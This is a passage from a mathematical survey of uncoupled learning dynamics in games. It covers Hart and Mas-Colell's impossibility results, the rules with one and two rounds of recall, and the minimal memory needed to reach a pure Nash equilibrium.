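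One suitable φ doubles z up to a distance of 1/3 from the centre, rotates the rim by 45 degrees and interpolates along each radius in between. Applying φ twice turns a point by at most 90 degrees, so z can return to itself only if neither step turns it. This requires z to be within 1/3 of the centre, where the two steps multiply it by four, so only the centre returns to itself. An interval would not work in place of the disc. On the interval from −1 to 1, φ(z) exceeds z just to the right of 0 but cannot exceed 1 at z = 1. Therefore φ(z) = z for some positive z, and both players at that z would form another equilibrium.

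The zero-trace argument does not apply to this game, because a player who has moved away from his best reply can tell from his own payoffs, and an uncoupled rule can therefore bring him back. The proof first shows that a convergent rule must bring him back, and then that doing so makes the centre unstable.

*Lemma 2.* Suppose y₁ is player 1's only best reply to y₂. Then player 1's velocity is zero at (y₁, y₂), and the eigenvalues of J₁, the 2 × 2 matrix of derivatives of his velocity with respect to his own position, have negative real parts. The same holds for player 2.

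For the proof, replace player 2's payoff function by −|x₂ − y₂|², so that he wants to be at y₂ whatever player 1 does. The only equilibrium of the new game is (y₁, y₂), so player 1 stands still there. His own payoffs are unchanged, so he also stands still there in the original game. Now apply this first half of the lemma to player 2 in the new game. His only best reply to every x₁ is y₂, so he stands still at y₂ wherever player 1 is, and the derivatives of his velocity with respect to x₁ are zero. The full Jacobian of the new game therefore looks like this, with each entry a 2 × 2 block:

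| Derivative of | with respect to x₁ | with respect to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's velocity** | J₁ | K |
| **Player 2's velocity** | 0 | L |

Because of the zero block, its eigenvalues are those of J₁ and those of L. By assumption they all have negative real parts, so the eigenvalues of J₁ do too. J₁ is the same in the original game because the rule is uncoupled.

Return now to the disc game itself. Near the centre, player 1's best reply to x₂ is 2x₂. By Lemma 2 he stands still at (2x₂, x₂) for every small x₂. Differentiating this identity with respect to x₂ shows that twice J₁ plus the block of derivatives with respect to x₂ is zero, so that second block equals −2J₁. Player 2 is in the same position, which gives the Jacobian at the centre:

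| Derivative of | with respect to x₁ | with respect to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's velocity** | J₁ | −2J₁ |
| **Player 2's velocity** | −2J₂ | J₂ |

*Lemma 3.* If the eigenvalues of J₁ and J₂ have negative real parts, the full Jacobian has an eigenvalue with a positive real part.

The simplest case is J₁ = J₂ = −I, where I is the identity matrix. Near the centre this is the best-response dynamic, ẋ₁ = 2x₂ − x₁ and ẋ₂ = 2x₁ − x₂. Each player corrects his own displacement, but towards a point twice as far from the centre as the other player. The full Jacobian has eigenvalues 1 and −3, each occurring twice. If the players are at opposite points z and −z, their distance from the centre shrinks as e^(−3t). If they are at the same point z, each moves towards 2z with velocity z, so their distance from the centre grows as e^t.

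To prove the lemma in general, let S be the sum of the products of the four eigenvalues taken three at a time. A direct calculation gives S = −3[det(J₁)·trace(J₂) + det(J₂)·trace(J₁)]. The assumption about J₁ and J₂ makes both determinants positive and both traces negative, so S is positive. In the example, S = 12. Hart and Mas-Colell's published proof concludes at once that some eigenvalue has a positive real part. On their web page, Hart and Mas-Colell later added a note that completes this step by distinguishing three cases. Suppose, to the contrary, that no real part is positive:

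- With four real eigenvalues, each product of three is zero or negative, and so is S.
- With two real eigenvalues r and s and one complex pair α ± βi, S = 2αrs + (r + s)(α² + β²). This cannot be positive when r, s and α are all zero or negative.
- With two complex pairs α ± βi and γ ± δi, S = 2α(γ² + δ²) + 2γ(α² + β²), which again cannot be positive.

Since S is positive, at least one real part must be positive.

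This proof compares the disc game with games that are far from it, because Lemma 2 replaces player 2's payoffs with ones that do not depend on player 1's choice anywhere. An appendix to the paper removes this weakness. The lemma is needed only near the centre, where φ is small, so Hart and Mas-Colell use target functions that are constant there and differ from φ by at most a fixed multiple of ε everywhere. Farther from the centre, they rotate φ slightly so that no new equilibria appear. The comparison games can then be made arbitrarily close to the disc game.

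### What each condition does

The theorem depends on uncoupledness, because the rule ẋ = x* − x meets every other condition in both examples. Hart and Mas-Colell also note a similar result about markets. Saari and Simon showed in 1978 that no process can guarantee convergence to equilibrium prices in general if it meets conditions similar to uncoupledness, such as not letting the price of one good respond to the markets for other goods.

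Still, the proofs depend on a derivative and on the signs of eigenvalues, so the contradiction may come from the assumptions of smoothness and hyperbolic stability, which look like technical conveniences.

Part of the argument needs neither smoothness nor convergence. In Jordan's game, player 1 must stand still whenever player 2 is at 1/2, because the rule is uncoupled and every equilibrium must be a rest point. This holds even for discontinuous rules. If the rule is also smooth, its Jacobian at the equilibrium has zero trace. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong show for their quantum version that this forces an eigenvalue with a real part of zero or more, without assuming convergence.

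Hyperbolic stability is a stronger assumption than the proof needs. Hart and Mas-Colell note that in Jordan's game it is enough to assume that the determinant of the Jacobian, cde, is not zero. The equilibrium then repels almost every nearby path. The eigenvalues are all zero only if cde = 0, and in that case the linear approximation does not determine whether paths converge.

The condition excludes some rules that converge slowly. In one dimension, every path of ẋ = −x³ converges to 0, although the derivative of −x³ is zero there. A path starting from 0.1 takes 4,950 units of time to reach 0.01, compared with 2.3 under ẋ = −x. For Jordan's game, the theorem does not exclude an uncoupled rule with cde = 0 that converges slowly to the equilibrium in this way.

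Smoothness is the more serious restriction, as matching pennies shows. No smooth uncoupled rule meets all four conditions in a neighbourhood of that game, because the real parts of the rule's two eigenvalues add up to zero. But the best-response dynamic, which is uncoupled and not smooth, converges there. Each player's probability of heads, p or q, moves toward 0 or 1 with a velocity that jumps when the other player's probability crosses 1/2. The sum |2p − 1| + |2q − 1| shrinks like e^(−t), and in nearby games a suitably weighted sum does the same. The smoothness condition therefore rules out success in this neighbourhood, since missing information alone does not prevent it.

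In Jordan's game, however, the best-response dynamic, which is not smooth, fails to reach equilibrium from almost every starting point nearby. The players settle into a pattern in which they change direction one at a time. While they are still close to equilibrium, each change leaves them about 1.6 times as far away as the last, and they end up in a cycle of six steps. This does not prove that every non-smooth uncoupled rule fails near Jordan's game, and neither does the theorem, which covers only smooth rules.

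Some regularity is still worth requiring because it helps prevent hidden memory. A probability is a real number with infinitely many digits. If a rule could respond to the hundredth decimal place, players might be able to store messages or records of the past in the far digits of their mixed actions. The rule could then have memory even though it formally used only the current state.

For some games, impossibility holds even without assuming smoothness or uncoupledness. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) studied all deterministic, continuous and memoryless rules, including those in which players know one another's payoffs. They used a two-player variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop with six sides. Under any such rule, either some paths in this game fail to end up at equilibrium, or arbitrarily small errors allow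 play to cycle. This is because a set that attracts the whole space of mixed actions must share certain topological features with that space, such as having no holes, but the loop of equilibria has a hole.

This obstacle depends on a continuum of equilibria, which Jordan's game and the disc game do not have. For non-degenerate games, Milionis and colleagues show how to construct a convergent rule using knowledge of all the payoffs. Continuity and lack of memory therefore do not by themselves prevent convergence in games with a single well-behaved equilibrium, so the result of Milionis and colleagues does not make the 2003 theorem redundant.

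### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns convergence to exact equilibria. An approximate equilibrium is easy to reach in the small family around Jordan's game. If every player moves to 1/2 regardless of payoffs, player i can gain at most |aᵢ − 1|/4 by deviating, which is at most 0.025 when every aᵢ is between 0.9 and 1.1. In larger families, no fixed set of strategies is an approximate equilibrium of every game.

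*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* examines a class of rules based on smoothed best replies, in which a player's probabilities change gradually with his expected payoffs instead of jumping to the best action. The rest point of these rules is a smoothed equilibrium, which approaches the true one as the smoothing shrinks. If the true equilibrium lies in a region that satisfies a condition called uniform stability, all the rules in the class converge locally to the smoothed equilibrium, provided that players adjust in small enough steps. If the equilibrium is not uniformly stable, some of the rules are unstable at every step size once the smoothing is slight enough.

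The theorem also does not cover discrete time, but much the same argument applies to deterministic rules that map the current mixed actions smoothly to the next ones. A player who has to stay put along a line in Jordan's game keeps the same mixed action there, which puts 1 on the diagonal of the Jacobian instead of 0. The three eigenvalues then add up to 3. Stability in discrete time would require each of them to be smaller than 1 in absolute value, so they could not add up to 3. The result changes more when players see only one another's actions and choose their own at random. Hart and Mas-Colell studied that setting in 2006 and found that a version of the impossibility returns if players recall only the last round.

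Players can also get around the theorem by searching at random, provided that they can recognise an equilibrium together. Hart and Mas-Colell (2012), in *Simple Adaptive Strategies*, wrote that the deterministic result "could not be the end of the story", since learning models usually involve discrete time and random moves.

Finally, the state x contains only the current mixed actions, so players keep no other record of the past. Toonsi and Shamma argue that the restriction in 2003 was the combination of uncoupledness with this limited state, since earlier work had already found an uncoupled rule with extra internal variables that learns the equilibrium of the counterexample game. Each internal variable adds an entry to the diagonal of the Jacobian, and that entry can be negative, so the trace no longer has to be zero. But *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*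 (2023) shows that any given linear rule of one such type, higher-order gradient play, still fails in some version of Jordan's game made by multiplying player 1's payoffs by a constant, which doesn't change the equilibrium.

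## Players who recall only the last round

The 2003 theorem covers only deterministic rules, so it does not rule out random ones. But players cannot simply try actions at random until they hit an equilibrium and then stop. Hart and Mas-Colell point out at the start of their 2006 paper that no player can tell alone when to stop, because he does not know whether the others are best-replying.

A player with 1-recall who was best-replying in the last round cannot tell whether everyone else was too, so he has to behave the same way in either case. If everyone else was, he should repeat his action, because changing it would move play away from an equilibrium. If someone else was not, the players may never reach an equilibrium unless he changes his action.

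Theorem 1 of the 2006 paper shows that no uncoupled, stationary rule with 1-recall guarantees almost sure convergence to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one, no matter how the players randomise.

### Why a best-replying player has to stay

Suppose some rule did guarantee convergence. Take an action combination a at which player 1 is best-replying.

1. Keep player 1's payoffs and change the other players' payoffs so that a becomes the only pure equilibrium.
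2. In the new game, play must eventually settle on a. If the players left a with some probability δ > 0, they would do so with the same probability every time they played a, because the rule is stationary and has 1-recall. The chance of staying for t more rounds would be (1 − δ)ᵗ, which tends to zero. So δ = 0, and player 1 repeats his action for certain.
3. Player 1 has the same payoffs in both games. Since the rule is uncoupled, he also repeats his action for certain in the original game.

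The argument is a discrete version of the one that made player 1 stand still in Jordan's game.

Step 1 is easy when player 1 has a unique best reply. We can give each of the other players a payoff of 1 for his current action and 0 for any other. Each then prefers his current action whatever the others do, and player 1 has only one best reply to those actions, so a is the only equilibrium. If player 1 has several best replies, this change creates several equilibria. The rule could then move from a to another equilibrium without violating its guarantee, and step 2 would fail. That case requires a more careful choice of payoffs.

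### A two-player game that traps the search

Hart and Mas-Colell first apply the argument to the three-action game described at the beginning, whose only pure equilibrium is (γ, γ). Every payoff in it is 0 or 1, and the table shows who gets 1:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **α** | First player | Second player | First player |
| **β** | Second player | First player | First player |
| **γ** | Second player | Second player | Both players |

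At (α, γ) the first player is best-replying, but β and γ would give him the same payoff. Raising the second player's payoff to 2 at (α, γ) and (γ, α) makes (α, γ) the only pure equilibrium. The second player's best reply to α is then γ, and his best reply to both β and γ is α. The first player's only best reply to α is α, so neither (β, α) nor (γ, α) is an equilibrium, which leaves only (α, γ). Similar changes work for the other cells with ties.

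A best-replying player therefore has to repeat his action everywhere in this game. The table goes through the eight combinations other than (γ, γ):

| Last round | Who was best-replying | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| (α, α) | First player | (α, any action) |
| (α, β) | Second player | (any action, β) |
| (α, γ) | First player | (α, any action) |
| (β, α) | Second player | (any action, α) |
| (β, β) | First player | (β, any action) |
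| (β, γ) | First player | (β, any action) |
| (γ, α) | Second player | (any action, α) |
| (γ, β) | Second player | (any action, β) |

In every row, the player who has to repeat his action is playing α or β, so the next combination also contains an α or a β, and play never reaches (γ, γ).

Occasional mistakes would free the players from this trap, but they would also move them away from the equilibrium. Suppose a player who is not best-replying picks each of his three actions with equal probability, while a best-replying player repeats his action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random in the same way. From each of the eight other combinations, the chance of moving to (γ, γ) is ε/9. At (γ, γ), each player repeats his action with probability 1 − 2ε/3. In the long run, the players spend a share 1/(13 − 4ε) of all rounds at the equilibrium. With ε at 1 per cent, this is about 7.7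 per cent, less than the 11.1 per cent they would achieve by always playing at random.

The trap also depends on players switching only between definite actions and seeing only definite actions. If the second player could switch at (α, α) to a mixed action with probability 0.4 on α and 0.6 on β, and the first player could see those probabilities, the first player would earn 0.4 from α but could earn 0.6 from β. Neither player would then be best-replying, so both would be free to jump to (γ, γ). *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) proves that in every finite game, some equilibrium can be reached from any profile of mixed actions by changing only the mixed actions of players who are not best-replying. The proof, like this example, makes more players dissatisfied before making everyone satisfied. It does not supply a learning rule, and players with 1-recall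 could not follow the path because they never see one another's probabilities.

### A three-player game without ties

The first example relies on ties, so it leaves open whether 1-recall is enough in generic games. Hart and Mas-Colell's second example is generic. Three players each choose α, β or γ, and their payoffs depend on how many of them choose γ:

| Players choosing γ | Payoffs |
|---|---|
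| None | Each player gets 4 if his action differs from that of the player before him, and 0 if it is the same |
| One | The player choosing γ gets 1; the other two get 3 each if their actions differ, and 2 each if they are the same |
| Two | Everyone gets 0 |
| Three | Everyone gets 6 |

As long as nobody chooses γ, this is essentially Jordan's game. Each player always has a unique best reply. If neither of the others chooses γ, he should mismatch the player before him (for player 1, this is player 3). If exactly one of them chooses γ, he should mismatch the other one. If both choose γ, he should choose γ too. The only pure equilibrium is (γ, γ, γ).

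Suppose the players start at (α, β, α). Player 2 mismatches player 1 and player 3 mismatches player 2, so both are best-replying and must stay. Only player 1 can move:

- If he plays α, nothing changes.
- If he plays β, the players are at (β, β, α). Players 1 and 3 are now best-replying, and only player 2 can move.
- If he plays γ, the players are at (γ, β, α). Players 2 and 3 still mismatch each other, which is their best reply when player 1 chooses γ. Again only player 1 can move.

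The same thing happens at every combination that contains both an α and a β. A player choosing α and a player choosing β are both best-replying and must repeat their actions, so the next combination also contains both. Play stays within these 12 of the 27 combinations, none of which has more than one γ, so it never reaches (γ, γ, γ).

The players cannot reach a mixed equilibrium from this starting point either, even if only their long-run joint frequencies of play have to match it. The game has two mixed equilibria. In one, everyone plays α and β with probability 1/2 each. In the other, everyone plays α and β with probability 1/4 each and γ with probability 1/2. Both equilibria give positive probability to (α, α, α) and (β, β, β), but neither profile occurs on any path from (α, β, α).

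### Why two players without ties succeed

Two-player generic games are an exception. Hart and Mas-Colell's Proposition 2 gives a 1-recall rule that reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in every such game that has one. A player repeats his last action if it was a best reply to the other player's, and otherwise chooses among all his actions with equal probability.

Every pure equilibrium is an absorbing state under this rule, because both players repeat their actions there. The players can also reach one from any other combination (a₁, a₂). Let (ā₁, ā₂) be a pure equilibrium. At least one player, say player 2, is not best-replying at (a₁, a₂). With positive probability, he switches to ā₂ while player 1 repeats a₁. If a₁ is ā₁, they are now at the equilibrium. Otherwise player 1 is not best-replying, because ā₁ is his only best reply to ā₂. With positive probability, he then switches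 to ā₁ while player 2 repeats ā₂, whether or not player 2 is best-replying. The players can therefore reach an equilibrium within two rounds from any combination, and since there are finitely many combinations, they eventually do.

The proof uses unique best replies only at the step where player 1 has to be dissatisfied with a₁. In the three-action game above, player 2 may switch to γ, but player 1 earns 1 against γ whatever he does, so he is content to stay at α. If both players earned 1.01 at (γ, γ), the tie would disappear, and the same rule would reach (γ, γ) after 24 rounds on average when started from a combination without a γ.

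The rule would succeed if the tie were broken for just one player. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues, 2024) proves that the rule succeeds in any two-player game with a pure equilibrium at which one player has a unique best reply. Suppose it is player 1. If player 2 is dissatisfied, the argument above works unchanged. If only player 1 is dissatisfied, he may be able to choose an action that makes player 2 dissatisfied, and the same argument then applies. If he has no such action, player 2 is satisfied with his current action whatever player 1 does, so player 1 only has to find a best reply to it.

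It matters that a dissatisfied player tries all his actions, not just better ones. Yongacoglu and colleagues illustrate this with a game that adds a third action, γ, to a version of matching pennies. If neither player chooses γ, the winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. If only one does, both get 0, and if both do, each gets 9.

If neither player starts with γ and both switch only to actions that would raise their payoffs, neither ever chooses γ, because a player who chooses it alone gets 0. Under the rule of Proposition 2, the loser may try γ anyway. Both players then get 0 and are dissatisfied, and they have a 1/9 chance of playing (γ, γ) in the next round.

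With three players, unique best replies no longer guarantee that dissatisfaction spreads. In the three-player game above, a player who switches to γ gives neither of the others a reason to follow, since each wants γ only when both of the others have chosen it. With one player fixed at γ, the other two can settle on (α, β), (β, α) or (γ, γ). Yongacoglu and colleagues show that the rule succeeds with any number of players if the game has a pure equilibrium with unique best replies and, whenever some but not all of the players are fixed at their actions in that equilibrium, the game among the rest has only one pure equilibrium.

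### The exact boundary

Jaggard and colleagues determined for which numbers of players and actions one round of recall is enough. They needed to study only the rule of Proposition 2, because if it fails on the class of all games of a given size, or of all generic games of that size, every other historyless rule fails on that class too. Any successful rule must make players who are already best-replying repeat their actions, as the rule of Proposition 2 does. For the other players, the rule of Proposition 2 gives every action a positive probability, so any path possible under another successful rule is also possible under this one.

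| Players and actions | Random rule, all games | Random rule, generic games | Deterministic rule, all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, at least one with two actions | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Two players, each with three or more actions | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Three players, at least one with two actions | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Three players, each with three or more actions | Fails | Fails | Fails |
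| Four or more players | Fails | Fails | Fails |

"Succeeds" means that some uncoupled, stationary rule with 1-recall reaches a pure equilibrium from every starting point in every game of that size that has one.

When one of two players has only two actions, ties do not stop play from reaching an equilibrium, because if one of his actions is not a best reply, the other must be. Suppose he is best-replying with an action that belongs to some equilibrium. The other player, if dissatisfied, may then switch to the matching equilibrium action. If the two-action player is instead best-replying with an action that belongs to no equilibrium, the other player must be dissatisfied and may switch to a best reply. The result cannot be an equilibrium, so the two-action player is now dissatisfied, and his only alternative is an action that belongs to an equilibrium.

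For three-player generic games in which one player has two actions, Jaggard and colleagues treat the other two as a single player who chooses pairs of actions. This works because, in a two-player generic game where neither player has an action that is always best, the rule can lead from any non-equilibrium combination of actions to any other combination. They deal separately with games in which a player has such an action.

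To prove the failures, they start from a few small games and extend them with two reductions.

**Adding actions.** If the rule succeeded in all games of some size, it would also succeed when one player had one action fewer. The players could pretend to play the larger game, treating the missing action as a copy of one of that player's existing actions. Whenever he plays the copied action, each player tosses a coin to decide whether to treat it as the original or the copy. With positive probability, all the tosses match a path that leads to equilibrium in the larger game. So failure at one game size implies failure at every size with more actions. The copy creates a tie in payoffs, so this argument does not apply to generic games.

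If the rule succeeded with an extra player, it would also succeed without that player, because the others could imagine one who always prefers the same action and whose choice does not affect them. Adding this imaginary player creates no ties in the best replies, so the argument also holds for generic games.

For the class of all games, the argument starts from the three-action game of Hart and Mas-Colell and a game with three players who have two actions each. In the second game, player 3 always earns 1 from tails, and earns 1 from heads only if the other two both show heads. While he shows tails, players 1 and 2 play matching pennies. While he shows heads, each of them wants to show heads. The only pure equilibrium is for all three to show heads, but once player 3 shows tails, he is always best-replying and so never switches to heads. The two reductions extend these failures to games of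 every size except two-player games in which one player has two actions.

For generic games with three players, Jaggard and colleagues add actions to Hart and Mas-Colell's example. A player who uses an added action earns nothing, and the others respond to it as they would to γ, so the trap remains. Jaggard and colleagues also need an example with four players. In its smallest version, everyone shows heads or tails, and players 3 and 4 want to match each other. If players 3 and 4 both show heads, players 1 and 2 play matching pennies. Otherwise, players 1 and 2 want to match each other. The game has pure equilibria in which players 3 and 4 show tails. But if players 3 and 4 start on heads, they stay there because they already match, and players 1 and 2 never settle.

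Deterministic rules fail even in the smallest games. Suppose two players each show heads or tails and both want to match. At (heads, tails) both are dissatisfied, and both must switch, because if the first player stayed, he would also stay in a game where the second player always preferred tails, and play would be stuck there even though (tails, tails) is an equilibrium. So both switch to (tails, heads), then switch back, and never match. Players who randomise have an even chance of matching in each round. If one player has two actions and the other has more, Jaggard and colleagues prevent convergence by choosing the two-action player's payoffs to suit the other player's rule, so that he leaves his equilibrium action whenever she is about to return to hers. For all other sizes, random rules fail, so deterministic rules do too.

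### How common the failures are

Theorem 1 requires success in every game, but the games in which 1-recall fails are unusual. In the three-player trap, exactly one player is dissatisfied at every combination of actions. If ten players have two actions each and their preferences are random, the chance that exactly one is dissatisfied at a given combination is about 1 per cent. Usually several players can move, so the search can go in many more directions.

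*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) measures how often a simple historyless rule succeeds. In each round, every player switches to a best reply with some fixed probability and otherwise repeats his last action. Among generic games with a pure equilibrium, the share in which this rule can fail shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows, provided that each player has few actions relative to the number of players. The rule of Proposition 2 does at least as well, because it can follow every path of best replies.

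The result changes when the number of players is fixed and they have many actions. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, found that in the limit of many actions, the rule succeeds in at least about 98.7 per cent of generic three-player games with a pure equilibrium. With four players the figure is about 99.998 per cent. With two players, the share of games in which best replies lead to equilibrium from every starting point tends to zero. Proposition 2 guarantees success in these games, but they are so rare that nearly all of the success with two players and many actions comes from trying actions that are not best replies.

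These percentages weight every possible ranking of outcomes by the players equally, but games that arise in practice have more structure. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that potential games, which economists use to model traffic congestion, almost never occur under this weighting. They also expect the number of rounds the best-reply rule needs to grow exponentially, and the percentages measure only whether play reaches an equilibrium.

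## Two rounds of recall, and the least memory needed for pure equilibria

With one more round of recall, the exceptions disappear. Theorem 3 of the 2006 paper by Hart and Mas-Colell gives an uncoupled, stationary rule with 2-recall that reaches a pure equilibrium with probability one in every game that has one. It works for any number of players, with or without ties. Before each round, a player looks at the last two:

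- If everyone played the same actions in both rounds, and his own action was a best reply, he plays it again.
- In every other case, he picks one of his actions at random, all with equal probability.

A player needs only his own payoffs for this, because he can see whether the two rounds were identical and check his own best reply.

### Why the rule works

The state of the process is the pair of combinations played in the last two rounds. Every state belongs to one of four classes:

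| Class | Last two rounds | Next round |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | The same equilibrium twice | Everyone repeats |
| Hit | Two different combinations, the later one an equilibrium | Everyone randomises |
| Search | Two different combinations, the later one not an equilibrium | Everyone randomises |
| False repeat | The same combination twice, not an equilibrium | Best-replying players repeat, the others randomise |

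Settled states are absorbing. From any other state, the players can reach a settled state within three rounds. After a false repeat, at least one player randomises and may change his action, which leads to a hit or a search. From a search, the players may all happen to play a pure equilibrium, which is a hit. From a hit, they may play the same equilibrium again, and then they have settled. Since the number of states is finite, they eventually settle with probability one.

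The argument against 1-recall does not apply here, because players may leave an equilibrium they have played once, as long as they stay after playing it twice. A best-replying player can therefore change actions in most rounds.

Hart and Mas-Colell describe the rule as a combination of search and testing. The search is random. Each player privately tests whether he is best-replying, but they all test in the same round because they can all see when everyone's actions have been repeated. If everyone passes, they all repeat their actions again, which leads to the same test, and play stays there forever. If someone fails, he randomises, and once he changes his action the repetition ends. The players who passed can then change their actions too, although they don't know whose payoffs caused the change.

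This is what the players lacked in the three-player game of the last section. At (α, β, α), only player 1 was dissatisfied, and players 2 and 3 had to stay. Under the 2-recall rule, they stay only while the combination repeats, so as soon as player 1 switches, all three randomise and have a 1/27 chance of playing (γ, γ, γ) in the next round. Starting from (α, β, α), they need about 775 rounds on average to play (γ, γ, γ) twice in a row.

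### The expected time in the three-action game

The two-player game with three actions, whose only pure equilibrium is (γ, γ), is small enough to work out by hand. Let S, H and F be the expected numbers of further rounds until the players have played (γ, γ) twice in a row, starting from a search, a hit and a false repeat, respectively.

From a search, all nine combinations are equally likely in the next round. One of them is (γ, γ), one repeats the last combination, and the other seven continue the search. From a hit, the players repeat (γ, γ) with probability 1/9 and otherwise go back to searching. After a false repeat, exactly one of the two players is best-replying, and he repeats his action, which is α or β. The other picks each of his actions with probability 1/3. So they play the same combination yet again with probability 1/3 and otherwise return to the search, but they cannot go straight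 to (γ, γ). This gives three equations:

S = 1 + (7/9)S + (1/9)H + (1/9)F

H = 1 + (8/9)S

F = 1 + (1/3)F + (2/3)S

The last equation simplifies to F = S + 1.5. Substituting for H and F in the first gives S = 103.5, and then H = 93 and F = 105.

If both players randomised in every round, they would need 9 + 81 = 90 rounds on average to play (γ, γ) twice in a row. False repeats add the other 13.5 rounds. The players spend most of the time confirming the equilibrium, because after playing it once they have only a 1/9 chance of playing it again in the next round. On average, they play (γ, γ) and leave it eight times before they settle on it.

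The players can shorten this time by changing actions less often. The proof requires only that a player who randomises gives every action a positive probability. If he repeats his last action with probability 1/2 and picks each of the other two with probability 1/4, the average time from a combination without a γ falls to about 71 rounds.

Hart and Mas-Colell report a remark by Aniol Llorente that one player needs only 1-recall if all the others have 2-recall. In the three-action game, suppose the first player uses the 1-recall rule of the last section and the second uses the 2-recall rule. At (α, α), the first player stays and the second may switch to β. The first is then dissatisfied, and the second is best-replying but has not seen a repetition, so both randomise and may jump to (γ, γ). From (α, α) they take 78 rounds on average to settle. This is faster than when both have 2-recall, because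 at (γ, γ) the first player stays at once and only the second has to repeat by chance. The two players cannot both have 1-recall, because they would then get stuck in this same game.

### Rules without randomness

Players who do not randomise have to search systematically and keep track of how far they have got. One round of recall is never enough for this, but Jaggard and colleagues found a deterministic rule with three rounds of recall that succeeds in all games with a pure equilibrium.

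The players first agree on a list of all the action combinations, which they go through in order and start again when they reach the end. The list does not depend on anyone's payoffs, so the rule can still be uncoupled. What they do next depends on which of three kinds of state they are in:

- **Query.** The last two rounds were identical, so the repeated combination is the current candidate. Each player repeats his action if it is a best reply, and otherwise switches to the first best reply on his own list of actions.
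- **Move-on.** The two rounds before the last were identical, but the last one was different. The players infer that someone rejected the repeated combination, and they play the one after it on the list.
- **Repeat.** In all other cases, they play the last combination again, which makes it the new candidate.

In the three-action game, suppose the list runs (α, α), (α, β), (α, γ), (β, α) and so on up to (γ, γ). The table follows the players from the moment they test (α, γ):

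| Last three rounds | State | Next round |
|---|---|---|
| (β, β), (α, γ), (α, γ) | Query | (α, β), because the second player prefers β |
| (α, γ), (α, γ), (α, β) | Move-on | (β, α), the combination after (α, γ) |
| (α, γ), (α, β), (β, α) | Repeat | (β, α) |
| (α, β), (β, α), (β, α) | Query | (α, α), because the first player prefers α |

If the players have just played (α, α) twice, they reach (γ, γ) 22 rounds later and never leave it, even though it is the last combination on the list. The search takes at most three rounds per combination, so its length is roughly proportional to the number of combinations. If the players chose at random instead, the time they needed to hit one particular combination twice in a row would grow with the square of that number.

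The rule also works from any record of the last three rounds, even one that the players did not produce by following the rule. Every other state leads to a query within two rounds, and from there the search runs through the whole list. Computer scientists call a system self-stabilizing if it recovers like this from any starting state.

With 2-recall, players who see one combination followed by a different one cannot tell whether the second is a rejection of the first or a new candidate. Jaggard and colleagues remove this ambiguity in games where every player has at least four actions, by using the size of each player's step as a code.

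Each player numbers his actions in a circle, so that the first comes after the last. The list of combinations is ordered like the readings of a counter, so from one combination to the next each player's action either stays the same or moves one step forward. A player who rejects a candidate moves one step back, and one who is best-replying stays. When the players see that some have moved back and the others have stayed, they play the combination that follows the rejected one in the list. This moves each player zero, one or two steps forward from the last round, and the players treat such a change as a new candidate.

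For example, suppose two players with four actions each are testing (2, 3), and only the second player is dissatisfied. They play (2, 2) to reject (2, 3), and then play the next candidate, (2, 4). If both are best-replying at (2, 4), they keep playing it. If a player had only three actions, one step back would be the same as two steps forward, so the code would fail.

Each candidate now takes only two rounds. Extra actions help here because they give the players a larger set of signals, whereas for random rules with 1-recall they can only make success harder.

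Jaggard and colleagues conjectured that 2-recall is not always enough for deterministic players in games where at least one player has only two or three actions. The least sufficient recall in these games is either two rounds or three, and the conjecture appears to be open.

### Two players and one extra state

Recalling whole rounds wastes memory. In a 3-by-3 game, a machine needs 9² = 81 states to carry out an arbitrary 2-recall strategy. In 2010, Babichenko asked how few states are enough if players can choose what to store.

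For two players with m₁ and m₂ actions, the minimum is m₁ states of memory for the first player and m₂ + 1 for the second. Either player can have the extra state. In a 3-by-3 game, one player needs three states and the other needs four.

The first player has one state for each action and follows the 1-recall rule of the last section. The second player also has one state per action, plus a search state in which he picks an action at random. From the search state, he moves to any of his m₂ + 1 states with equal probability, even if he has just played a best reply. From any other state, he moves to the search state whenever his action is not a best reply.

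In the three-action game, suppose the first player is in his α state and the second is in his search state. If the second plays β, the first is dissatisfied, so both choose new states at random. The chance both choose γ is 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and if they do, they stay there forever. Unlike players using the 2-recall rule, they do not have to hit the equilibrium a second time by chance, because each is now in a state where he keeps playing γ. Starting from the α and search states, they take 82 rounds on average to settle.

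Babichenko shows that the same numbers of states are enough if players may randomise only when they change state, not when they choose an action. In the search state, the second player then always plays the action that is a best reply to the largest number of the first player's actions.

In the three-action game, three states, one per action, are too few when both players have only that many. For each of a player's actions, there is a game with his payoffs whose only pure equilibrium uses that action. His machine therefore needs at least one state in which he plays that action for certain and can remain. With only three states, he has exactly one such state per action, and he must stay in it whenever its action is a best reply. He then behaves like a best-replying player with 1-recall, and if both players do so, they can get trapped as before.

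They escape only if they begin at (γ, γ). A designer who chooses the starting states could arrange this, because each player can identify γ from their own payoffs. This no longer works with a fourth action, because there are then two games of this type in which the first player has the same payoffs but would have to start with different actions.

Babichenko states the lower bound for two-player games of any size, but the proof relies on the three-action game, so it applies only when each player has at least three actions. If one player has only two, the 1-recall rule succeeds in every game that has a pure equilibrium, and the players need only m₁ and m₂ states respectively.

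### More players, and machines that do not randomise

With three or more players, giving one of them an extra state is no longer enough in general, but Babichenko shows that it is enough to give each player i 2mᵢ states, where mᵢ is the number of his actions. For ten players with two actions each, that means four states per player, whereas there are over a million possible records of their last two rounds.

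Player i has two states for each of his mᵢ actions, and the two differ only in a private tag. The players form a circle, and each player's tag records his guess about the next player. The tag is 1 if he guesses that the next player is using the first action on that player's list, and 0 if he guesses any other action. A player keeps his state only if he is best-replying and his tag is right. Otherwise he moves to one of his 2mᵢ states at random.

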